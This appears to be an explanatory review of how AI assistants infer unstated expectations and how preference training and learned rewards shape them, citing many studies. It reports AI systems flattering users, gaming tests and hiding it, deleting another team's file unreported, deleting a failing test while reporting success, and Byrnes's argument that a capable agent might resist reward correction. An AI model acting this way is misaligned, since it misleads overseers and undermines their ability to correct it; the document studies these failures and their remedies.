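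The chart is good evidence of a failure to infer, because the examples showed the house style. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison had been with a designer on their first day. Epoch's own designer had presumably absorbed the style over time and may have known things that the examples do not make obvious.

In another failure, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' output in a pilot experiment that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities. This failure had little to do with unstated expectations, because a competent researcher would have spotted the mistake without knowing anything about Epoch.

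A new employee can usually ask a colleague for feedback on a draft and then revise it, but the test did not allow this. Some of the missing 35 per cent may therefore reflect the lack of feedback. However, Hong and colleagues dropped simple charts from the tasks because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on its first try. The models can evidently meet some of Epoch's standards from a new hire's briefing alone.

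*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a second round, which included newer versions of the two leading models. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This result alone does not show whether the models misjudged what Epoch expected or made ordinary mistakes.

### Knowing what to infer and what to ask

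Requests that leave something out allow a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly what is missing. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone for a user. If the user wants a table for dinner, the agent can work out their usual restaurant from past reservations and orders. But it has to ask what time they want to eat tonight and how many people are coming, because the history doesn't show either.

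The seven leading agents in the test had particular trouble with details they could get only by asking. Nobody could have inferred these details, so the agents' mistake was not asking the user, who could have supplied them. A new assistant who booked a table for two at seven without checking would be making the same mistake. Preference training may make this mistake more common if people reward a finished answer over a question.

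*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports. It removed details from users' requests or made them vaguer, then measured how much of what the original request called for still appeared in the report. Losing even one key detail often lowered the score. The score fell most when the request lost a limit on its scope or a vaguer phrase replaced a technical term. Removing the user's preferences usually did less harm, and the effect was often too small to distinguish from chance.

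Suppose someone wants a report on electric buses in Europe since 2020 but asks only for "a report on electric buses". A human researcher given only that request would not know about Europe or 2020 either. The agent's lower score on the shorter request shows how much the missing details mattered, but it is little evidence of whether the agent is worse than a person at inferring what the user left out. Replacing a technical term with a vague phrase is a fairer test, because an expert might recognise what the user meant. The better agents generally lost more points when requests became vague, but they also started with higher scores.

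*AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 48 tasks with full information and again with parts missing, to separate the effect of the missing details from the agent's general ability. If an agent succeeds only with full information, asking a good question could have helped, but if it fails even then, the missing details were not what held it back. The results also depend on the software that assembles the model's information and handles its tools. The same change to that software made one model succeed more often and another less often, so a poor result may not be due to the model alone.

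An agent must also notice when information is missing. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with details removed, gives its agents a tool for asking the user and warns them that the task "may be missing critical information". It therefore tests whether agents can ask for the right thing once they have been warned. The manager who forwards the client's message gives no such warning, and may not realise that the assistant doesn't know about the ban on refunds.

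Sometimes the person making the request doesn't know anything is missing. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Either date qualifies her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she could lose the tax break if the sale slips past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra left this deadline out in all five attempts, and Anthropic's Opus pointed it out in all five.

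Neither model needed private information about Anna. The request gave the date she moved out and the rule is public, so a newly qualified adviser could have spotted the problem. Astra therefore failed to infer what a client would want to know, while Opus's result shows that current systems can make this inference. The benchmark's overall pass rates, the best of which is 10.8 per cent, are much weaker evidence about tacit understanding, because passing requires an agent to meet at least 95 per cent of the criteria for a whole job, including the calculations. Surge AI also sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in AI systems.

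Opus had noticed what Anna left out, but it was less careful when a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts. It told them that they were not legally married and should keep the accounts separate. Surge AI describes this as advice built on an unverified assumption.

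## What goes wrong when training optimises people's ratings?

Opus could have asked the separating couple whether they were legally married, but preference training may discourage such questions. If so, this is an example of claim 4, with people's approval as the proxy for good collaboration.

### A question or a guess

Suppose the manager asks for a letter without saying whether to offer the client a phone call. If the assistant guesses, it will be right 60 per cent of the time. The manager gives a draft 5 points if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong, so guessing scores 3.4 on average (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1). Asking a question scores 3, because it is sensible but leaves the letter unwritten. Training on these ratings therefore favours guessing. If the manager instead rated the whole job once the letter had gone out, asking first might score 4.5, with 5 points for the right letter minus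 half a point for the interruption.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues looked for this effect in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024). They had language models write turns in recorded conversations between people, and counted how often those turns included clarifying questions or acknowledgements of what the other person had said. The models' turns included fewer of these than people's did, and tended to read as if common ground already existed. Training on standard preference data reduced the questions and acknowledgements further. The gap between models and people could have many explanations, but the training result suggests that preference data is one cause.

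In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh and other colleagues later analysed logs of people using AI assistants. The assistants were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early misunderstandings also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. Logs cannot show how much of this difference comes from preference training, and newer models may ask more. Scoring whole interactions, as Chen and colleagues propose, would at least avoid penalising a question before its answer could help.

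### What the rater cannot see

People also rate what they believe a system did, which may differ from what it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Language models have since misled evaluators who lacked time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

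Lang and Forré describe a rating as a sum. Each feature of the behaviour contributes its value to the person, multiplied by how strongly the person believes it is present. Suppose the manager values polished prose at 2 points and a checked delivery date at 5, and assumes that the assistant always checks dates:

| Draft | Rating | Actual worth |
|---|---|---|
| Polished, date unchecked | 7 | 2 |
| Plain, date checked | 5 | 5 |

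Training on these ratings makes the worse draft more probable. But if the developers knew what the manager believed, they could use the ratings to work out how much the manager values polish and checking. The first rating is the value of polish plus the value of checking, and the second is the value of checking alone, so checking is worth 5 and polish 2. The developers could then score each draft on what it actually contained.

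If the manager gave a comparison instead of two ratings, the developers would learn only the difference, 2, which is the value of polish. They would learn nothing about the value of checking, because the manager assumed that both dates were right. Lang and Forré prove that such ambiguities disappear if the person's beliefs vary enough across the examples. Their work is theoretical, and in practice nobody has a list of a manager's beliefs. They make a preliminary proposal to estimate those beliefs with large pre-trained models.

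### Agreement

Raters can see whether a reply agrees with them, and they tend to like replies that do. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

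In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward's influence, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

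OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive test results and user feedback. It had no test specifically for sycophancy. Because the update combined several changes, the episode does not show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It does show that OpenAI relied on user approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it.

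### Polish and checking

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem among employees. If an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure, a worker with limited time will put less effort into the rest. For instance, a teacher paid by test scores may neglect what the tests don't cover.

Suppose the assistant has ten minutes for a letter, to divide between polishing the prose and checking the facts. Each activity has diminishing returns, and checking matters twice as much. With p minutes of polishing and c minutes of checking, the letter is worth √p + 2√c to the manager. But the manager notices only a tenth of the benefit of checking, and so gives a rating of √p + 0.2√c:

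| Polishing | Checking | Rating | Worth to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.98 | 7.07 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.68 | 6.71 |
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 3.20 | 5.00 |

Among splits in whole minutes, the first is best for the manager and the last gets the highest rating. Training would make an assistant that began with an even split less useful, while raising its ratings by about a fifth. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better paying a fixed wage than a bonus for the measurable part of the work. This works only if the employee will put some effort into both parts without a bonus, as the untrained assistant does here.

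### Searching too hard

The damage also depends on how hard the system searches for a high score. Suppose one in a thousand drafts from the assistant trained on clients' ratings promises a refund, and clients rate those drafts above all others. If the assistant sends the best-rated of ten drafts, it will promise a refund about 1 per cent of the time. With a thousand drafts, the chance rises to 63 per cent, and with ten thousand, a refund promise is almost certain.

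Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised the smaller models' scores and recorded what the large one thought of the results. For a system that picks the best of n drafts, they found that

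true quality = d(a − bd)

Quality here means the improvement over the original system, and d is how far the selection has moved the outputs away from what that system would usually write (d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n). The number a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| d | True quality |
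|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 10. Beyond that, the firm would have been better off with no optimisation. Halving b moves the peak to d = 10 and doubles its height, so with a more accurate reward model the firm can optimise further and reach higher quality.

These values of a and b are only for illustration. Picking the best of 1,000 drafts gives a d of about 2.4, and reaching a d of 5 would take some 200 billion drafts. If b were 0.2, though, the peak would come at a d of 2.5, or about 1,400 drafts. Reinforcement learning can move a system much further from its starting point than picking among drafts does. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve for reinforcement learning, d(a − b ln d), which also rises and then falls.

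OpenAI had already seen this pattern with human judges in 2020. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but with heavy optimisation they liked them less, even as the predicted scores kept rising. Skalse, whose work on reward hacking comes next, cites other experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, so a developer can't count on a gradual decline as a warning.

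### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if a system could score higher on it while doing worse at the real goal. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't score higher while doing worse for the owner, as long as it either cleans each room or leaves it.

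This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten. On average, the owner gets 1.9 points a day and the proxy gives 0.9. If the robot instead cleans only the attic, every day, its proxy score rises to 1 but the owner's total falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If a system can use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the real reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when considering only policies that score well on the proxy. Unhackable proxies that simplify the real reward exist if the system has to choose from a finite list of policies.

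The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but training may never take it, and the harm may be small. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative for this reason. They also cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built proxies for several environments. Optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so reward hacking is common but not universal, even when researchers look for it.

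Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that optimising a proxy can make a person's loss grow without limit. In their model, the person cares about several things that compete for the same resources, the proxy leaves out at least one, and the system keeps taking resources from whatever is left out. The proof makes the strong assumptions that each thing brings diminishing benefits, that each further gain in one requires giving up more of the others, and that optimisation continues indefinitely. In the example of the ten-minute letter, by contrast, the loss is limited, because the assistant can do no worse than stop checking altogether, which still leaves a polished letter worth about 3.2.

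### A partner who makes suggestions

A collaborator also has to judge what its partner proposes. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, by Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), uses a logic puzzle as an example. Four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the group must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are U, which might have an odd number behind it, and 9, which might have a vowel. A partner suggests turning over the 8, which is useless despite sounding sensible, because the rule allows anything behind an even number.

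Standard training treats a partner's suggestion as just another part of the situation. Nath and Krishnaswamy instead model the partner explicitly, as someone who can change what the collaborator ends up doing. They prove that a collaborator trained by preference training or ordinary reinforcement learning is generally not optimal once the partner has this influence, even if it is optimal for the task as its training represents it. The exceptions are when the influence is trivial or the reward already captures it perfectly. The theorem therefore shows a problem with the usual rewards, but not whether a better one would work or how large the loss is.

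Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training to discourage the collaborator from going along with a suggestion just because someone made it. The penalty grows with the difference between how likely the collaborator's reply is after the partner's suggestion and how likely the same reply would be if the collaborator had been told that the suggestion could not help. A penalty strength of 0.2 worked best. At 0.01, the collaborator could not distinguish good suggestions from bad, and at 1 it put consistency ahead of solving the task.

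Nath and Krishnaswamy tested small language models on the card puzzle and on a second task, working out the weights of coloured blocks with a balance. GPT-4o made the suggestions. The score for the blocks combines how much the group agreed on with how much of it was right:

| Training | Cards | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.71 | 5.97 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.82 | 9.56 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.81 | 7.37 |
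| With the added penalty | 0.88 | 14.06 |

The models trained with the penalty still made good use of their partner GPT-4o's suggestions. When the researchers hid those suggestions in a smaller test, the score on the blocks fell to 7.23.

No people took part in these conversations. Two copies of GPT-4o without the special training scored 0.91 and 15.23, slightly better than the small models that had it. They may have benefited from sharing the same habits or from having seen similar puzzles. Even so, a more capable model can apparently make up for much of what the theorem describes. The paper also briefly mentions that in early trials, rewarding agreement between the partners was counterproductive and often made their answers less correct, which bears more directly on claim 4.

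### Cheating in late 2026

Much of today's training uses people's ratings as well as automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system can exploit either. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent", and notes that people and AI judges are unreliable at spotting it. It therefore plants loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

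Leading models still cheat. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The models had to find hidden strings of text by a set route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that they took shortcuts and sometimes did things the rules explicitly prohibited.

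How often models cheat varies enormously. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the 20 models' scores:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
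| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. Small differences in score mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

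Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Like the robot that breaks the vase, it followed the literal request but ignored what everyone would have taken for granted.

A model can also do well on one version of a test and badly on another. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that a game would measure "your ability to play chess". In all 20 games, Astra used a chess program and did not mention it. Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, and added a definition that limited ability to the model's own reasoning. Astra then used the program in none of five games. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some apparent cheating happens because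 people don't state what they expect, although Astra's failure to mention the program is harder to excuse.

Tests can exaggerate or understate what happens in real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent removed a test it could not get to work, then reported that it had converted the tests. A user who read only this report would have given the agent a good rating.

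### What the remedies have achieved

Better raters would help most where the damage comes from what people overlook. If the manager noticed half the benefit of checking instead of a tenth, the split with the highest rating would be five minutes each. The letter would then be worth 6.71, close to the maximum of 7.07. Language models can help raters notice more. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

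Developers also use automated monitors to detect and penalise cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This also prevented cheating that the monitors did not detect, though only in small models with simple monitors.

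Detecting a cheat is less useful if other agents have already seen it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents could see their teammates' work. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

Another approach is to limit the optimisation itself. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which discourages large changes in behaviour that raise the score only slightly. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked much like stopping early, and it did not produce better outputs for a given distance from the starting point. Larger reward models and more comparisons did raise peak quality. Knowing when to stop also requires a separate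 measure of quality, because the proxy keeps rising after quality starts to fall. Moderate optimisation can still be very useful, since people preferred the best of the 2020 summaries even to summaries written by people.

Developers can also update the reward model by collecting new comparisons as the system changes. When Christiano, Leike and colleagues left this out in an experiment for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic later updated both the reward model and the assistant about once a week, and reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022) that this improved their data and models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory supports the practice, because a person who can revise the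 proxy during optimisation can avoid the unlimited loss.

New comparisons correct only the errors that raters notice. A client would soon complain about a promised refund that never arrived, and the next round of training could penalise such promises. But if the manager never checks the delivery dates, another hundred comparisons will contain the same mistake.

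## Can a learned reward capture what nobody can write?

A manager who overlooks a wrong delivery date may still notice at once that a draft sounds like somebody else wrote it. The case for learned rewards rests on such judgements. Leike and colleagues call their approach reward modelling. The reward model learns what the user wants, and the policy learns how to achieve it.

The programme assumes that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If the second assumption is true, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. The manager only has to say which letter is better, and the system learns through training which choices made it better.

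Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward exists. If there are any histories in which the assistant behaves as its user intends, a reward given every few steps, as long as the history so far is one of them, makes that behaviour optimal. Like the formula of Bowling and colleagues, this argument proves that a history-based reward exists but does not show how to find it. A reward model might be too small to represent it, need more feedback than people can give, or assign the wrong reward in situations that the feedback did not cover.

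Learning the reward might get easier as systems improve. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an agent that already has concepts such as fairness and cooperation could need much less feedback than one that has to learn them from scratch. Today's language models have learned a great deal about such concepts from text, so the manager could use comparisons to teach their own particular preferences rather than what makes a letter polite.

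### A backflip in under an hour

Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to a backflip. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit reward models to these choices, summing the predicted rewards over each clip, and trained the robot to increase its total predicted reward. For the next comparisons, the software chose the clips on which the reward models disagreed most.

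According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again over about 70 hours of simulated practice, using about 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour to make. A person would have taken far longer to judge every moment of that practice, so most of the time saved came from using the reward model to score it instead.

The researchers also wrote a reward for the backflip by hand, a short formula that combined the robot's backward rotation with its height and other movements. This took them two hours and produced backflips, although OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant". The backflip, which people often cite as easy to recognise and hard to specify, is therefore good evidence that judging can be quicker than writing a reward and give a better result. It is not an example of claim 2, because the handwritten reward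 worked.

On eight standard robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' written rewards. Atari games were harder. In Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

### Scoring the conversation instead of the reply

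A single reply can be as hard to judge as a short clip, as with the assistant's question about offering the client a phone call. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, designed a way to give the question credit for the letter:

1. The assistant writes a possible reply to the conversation so far.
2. A second language model plays the user, who has a particular goal, and the two continue for a few turns. The software can repeat this, because the conversation might go in several directions.
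3. The software scores each of the resulting conversations.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the reply in step 1.

In symbols, if m is the reply and R is the score for a conversation,

reward for m = average of R(past + m + simulated future)

R has three parts. It rises with how closely the final result matches a reference answer, falls with the amount of text the user has to read and write, and rises with another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. With invented numbers, the manager's letter might come out like this:

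| Assistant's reply | Match | Length penalty | Engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses and writes the letter | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Asks about the phone call first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

In a real programming example from Wu and colleagues, a judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a reply that guessed what the user needed to one that asked, but the reply that asked did better in simulated conversations.

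In a test of CollabLLM, 201 people recruited online each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an AI assistant. The assistant was either a small language model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the model after CollabLLM training. Training raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time than with the original model. They rated 57 per cent of the documents very good, up from 39 per cent. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

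Instructing the assistant to ask questions did not achieve the same result. People took longest with that assistant, and one said that it asked the same questions over and over. CollabLLM training did better but did not fully teach the model when to ask. In a separate test, a version trained on programming conversations asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent, but also on 28 per cent of clear ones, up from 10 per cent.

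To discourage useless questions, a training method has to identify which turns helped. According to *UserRL* (2025), one common way of dividing the reward treats all turns without an immediate reward alike, so an insightful question gets no more than a pointless one. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) instead learns a separate reward for each turn. In its example of a maths lesson, the first reply mattered most for clearing up an ambiguity, and it soon received the highest reward and kept it.

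CollabLLM's reward also depends on information that a real assistant would not have. For documents, Wu and colleagues used existing articles as the users' goals and scored how closely the assistant's documents matched them with BLEU, the translation metric that Leike and colleagues had cited as a poor proxy. The training still helped people in the user study, who had no finished article in mind. For the manager, a firm could use its archive of clients' messages paired with the letters the manager sent. The assistant could learn a lot about style from the archive, but a reward for matching it would also mark down a letter that was better than the manager's own.

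### Who plays the user?

Training on whole conversations requires many more conversations than people can supply, so researchers simulate the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the simulation matters. They changed only the simulated user and kept the assistant, the reward and the judges the same. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person, and another was the same model further trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

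In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51 per cent of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no detectable gain. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58 per cent against the original and 57 per cent against the other trained assistant, with margins of error of about 4 points. The first assistant's reward had also risen during training, but only with a partner unlike the people it later worked with. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write tidy messages, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

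Carroll and colleagues had found much the same in Overcooked, where agents improved by practising with a model of real players. The choice of training partner therefore matters as well as the reward. On a benchmark judged by language models, training with the realistic user helped most with creative writing, role-play and editing, and made no significant difference in maths and programming. This fits the idea that the training taught the assistant to accommodate people rather than to solve problems. A larger model trained on real messages brought a clear benefit, but a larger role-playing model did not.

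CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing model, yet people preferred it. Its participants wrote a specified type of document, while Suh and colleagues tested more open conversation, and the two studies used different rewards. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why role-playing succeeded in one and not the other. Both used small models, and neither followed people over weeks of work.

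Results that rest only on simulated users deserve less weight. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) reports gains of about 2 to 6 points on tasks such as planning a trip, but every task used a simulated user. Simulated users can also be less helpful than real people. In *UserRL*, people who played guessing games with the models went beyond answers like "yes", "no" or "maybe" and gave hints, such as that an event had happened in the past, "but not that far".

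### Criteria, corrections and personal rewards

Suh and colleagues used scores from two language models as their reward. These judges rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on a rubric, a written set of criteria. They could see the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out. A rubric falls between an explicit and a learned reward because people write the criteria, but the judge's training determines how it interprets them in a particular case.

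"Write tactfully" is a poor contract term because no court can verify it. But a language model can rate the tact of a thousand drafts, and training can use the ratings if they are accurate enough. So people only have to name a quality, not define it, which makes claim 2 less of an obstacle than it was for hand-written formulas. The rubric still leaves out anything nobody thinks to name. An assistant may also adapt to its judges' quirks, which is why Suh and colleagues used different judges for their benchmark.

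Another difficulty is that people want different things. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, examined 5,000 users of a public chatbot. About 50 per cent preferred full answers with background, 36 per cent preferred concise ones and the rest had no clear preference. If everyone with a preference compared one long answer with one short one, the long answer would win 58 per cent of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula would give it a score about 0.33 higher. A system that maximises this score will write long answers for everyone, including the 36 per cent who prefer short ones.

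Jin and colleagues tailor the reward to each user. A language model summarises the user's preferences from past conversations, and a reward model uses that summary to score 64 possible replies. Training then favours the best reply over the worst. A second method learns from corrections. If a user responds with "Could you provide more details?", the model revises its answer, and training favours the revision over the original. Both methods did better than the alternatives at personalisation and at following instructions, and a study with people had similar results.

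Users supply such corrections anyway. In a collection of more than a million conversations, about 27 per cent of users' messages tried again with feedback on the previous answer. Among messages after the fifth turn, 83 per cent did. Each time the manager wrote "this does not fit my style" or crossed out a sentence, the assistant would get evidence of an expectation that the manager had never stated.

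The summary may be the weak point, because the reward model can't use what the summary leaves out. Polanyi would expect a description of the manager's style to fit many other managers too. A reward model that used the manager's letters directly would avoid this problem, though it would need enough letters. Corrections also come only from people who notice something wrong and bother to say so.

### A reward for the whole collaboration

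Chen and colleagues think that these methods still fall short of what collaboration needs. They describe a programmer who at first accepts an assistant's code, becomes cautious after some bad suggestions, and relaxes as the assistant proves reliable again. What the programmer wants from the assistant changes along the way, so a score for one output at one moment can't represent it. They propose this goal instead (with simpler symbols):

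maximise E[ Σₜ r*(xₜ, pₜ, aₜ; past) ]

Here xₜ is the situation at step t, pₜ is what the person does, aₜ is what the AI system does, and "past" is everything that has happened between them. E is the average over the ways the collaboration might unfold. They also want the pair to do better than either partner would alone. If the manager's letter would earn 6 and the assistant's would earn 5, a joint letter has to earn more than 6.

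This formula is a history-based reward, added up over time and maximised, so it fits the reward hypothesis. It can include the manager's growing trust and the question that proved useful three turns later. Chen and colleagues therefore agree with Leike and colleagues that collaboration can have a reward, but disagree about what that reward should depend on.

The paper does not settle where the reward would come from. The star in r* marks the true reward, which nobody observes, and the paper does not estimate it for a whole collaboration. Chen and colleagues ask whether developers should gather evidence about the reward by questioning users or by watching them work.

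Both sources are unreliable. If developers ask the manager, they will hear about the polish and not about the dates that nobody checked. If they watch, they may see the manager approve twenty drafts in a row without changes. This could mean the drafts were excellent or the manager had stopped reading them, and a good reward would score the two cases very differently.

There is also too little evidence of either kind. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data on how people work with AI systems, and private companies own much of it. The paper grew out of a workshop with 70 participants, split roughly evenly between machine learning and the social sciences. The barrier they named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI systems interact.

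The formula also creates a new risk. The total depends on what the person does, so a system can raise it by changing the person. Chen and colleagues warn that an assistant might withhold information, or make its user more sceptical, because this improves later results. In the firm, an assistant that earned more reward when the manager made fewer corrections might learn to deliver its drafts at the end of the day, when the manager is too tired to correct them.

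### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose relying less on human judges. They object to "prejudgement", in which a person rates an action before seeing its effects. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only predict how the cake will taste, but someone who eats the cake can report it. A system trained on prejudgements also can't discover strategies that its judges underrate. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from what happens in the world, including how people feel afterwards.

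They recognise that a single measurement, such as profit, would make a poor goal for a general assistant. Their answer is a network that turns many measurements into one reward, depending on what the user asks for. If the user wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the combination. In a simple version, with measurements s and weights w,

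r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The assistant learns to maximise r, and the user's feedback changes the weights. For the client's letter, the measurements might include whether the client complains again, whether they place another order and how much it earns. If the assistant starts winning orders with reckless discounts, the manager objects, and the weight shifts from the number of orders to the profit. A few objections could steer a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton expect users can often correct a bad reward in this way before it does serious harm, though they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

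In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes responded that any measurement can go up for the wrong reasons. An AI system that maximises recorded steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's approval, the system could pressure the user into approving. Byrnes adds that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every set of weights becomes dangerous once a capable enough agent maximises the result.

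Developers now correct an agent by watching what it does, changing the reward if they dislike the behaviour, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but argues that an agent that plans well enough will foresee the correction and treat it as an obstacle. It might behave well until nobody can change it. Silver and Sutton assume that distress or complaints will change the reward in time, but such an agent would have a reason to prevent that.

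Neither side has an experiment that settles this. Byrnes supports the claim about every set of weights with examples, not a proof, and is responding to a proposal less than a page long. Silver and Sutton do not explain why an agent would leave its user free to complain. Byrnes also limits the argument to future agents that learn mainly from reward, since today's language models take much of their behaviour from human writing. Byrnes thinks a reward that would make such agents care about people probably exists but that nobody yet knows how to write it, which is claim 2 applied to a case where much more is at stake than a letter.

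### The letter today and the letter in six weeks

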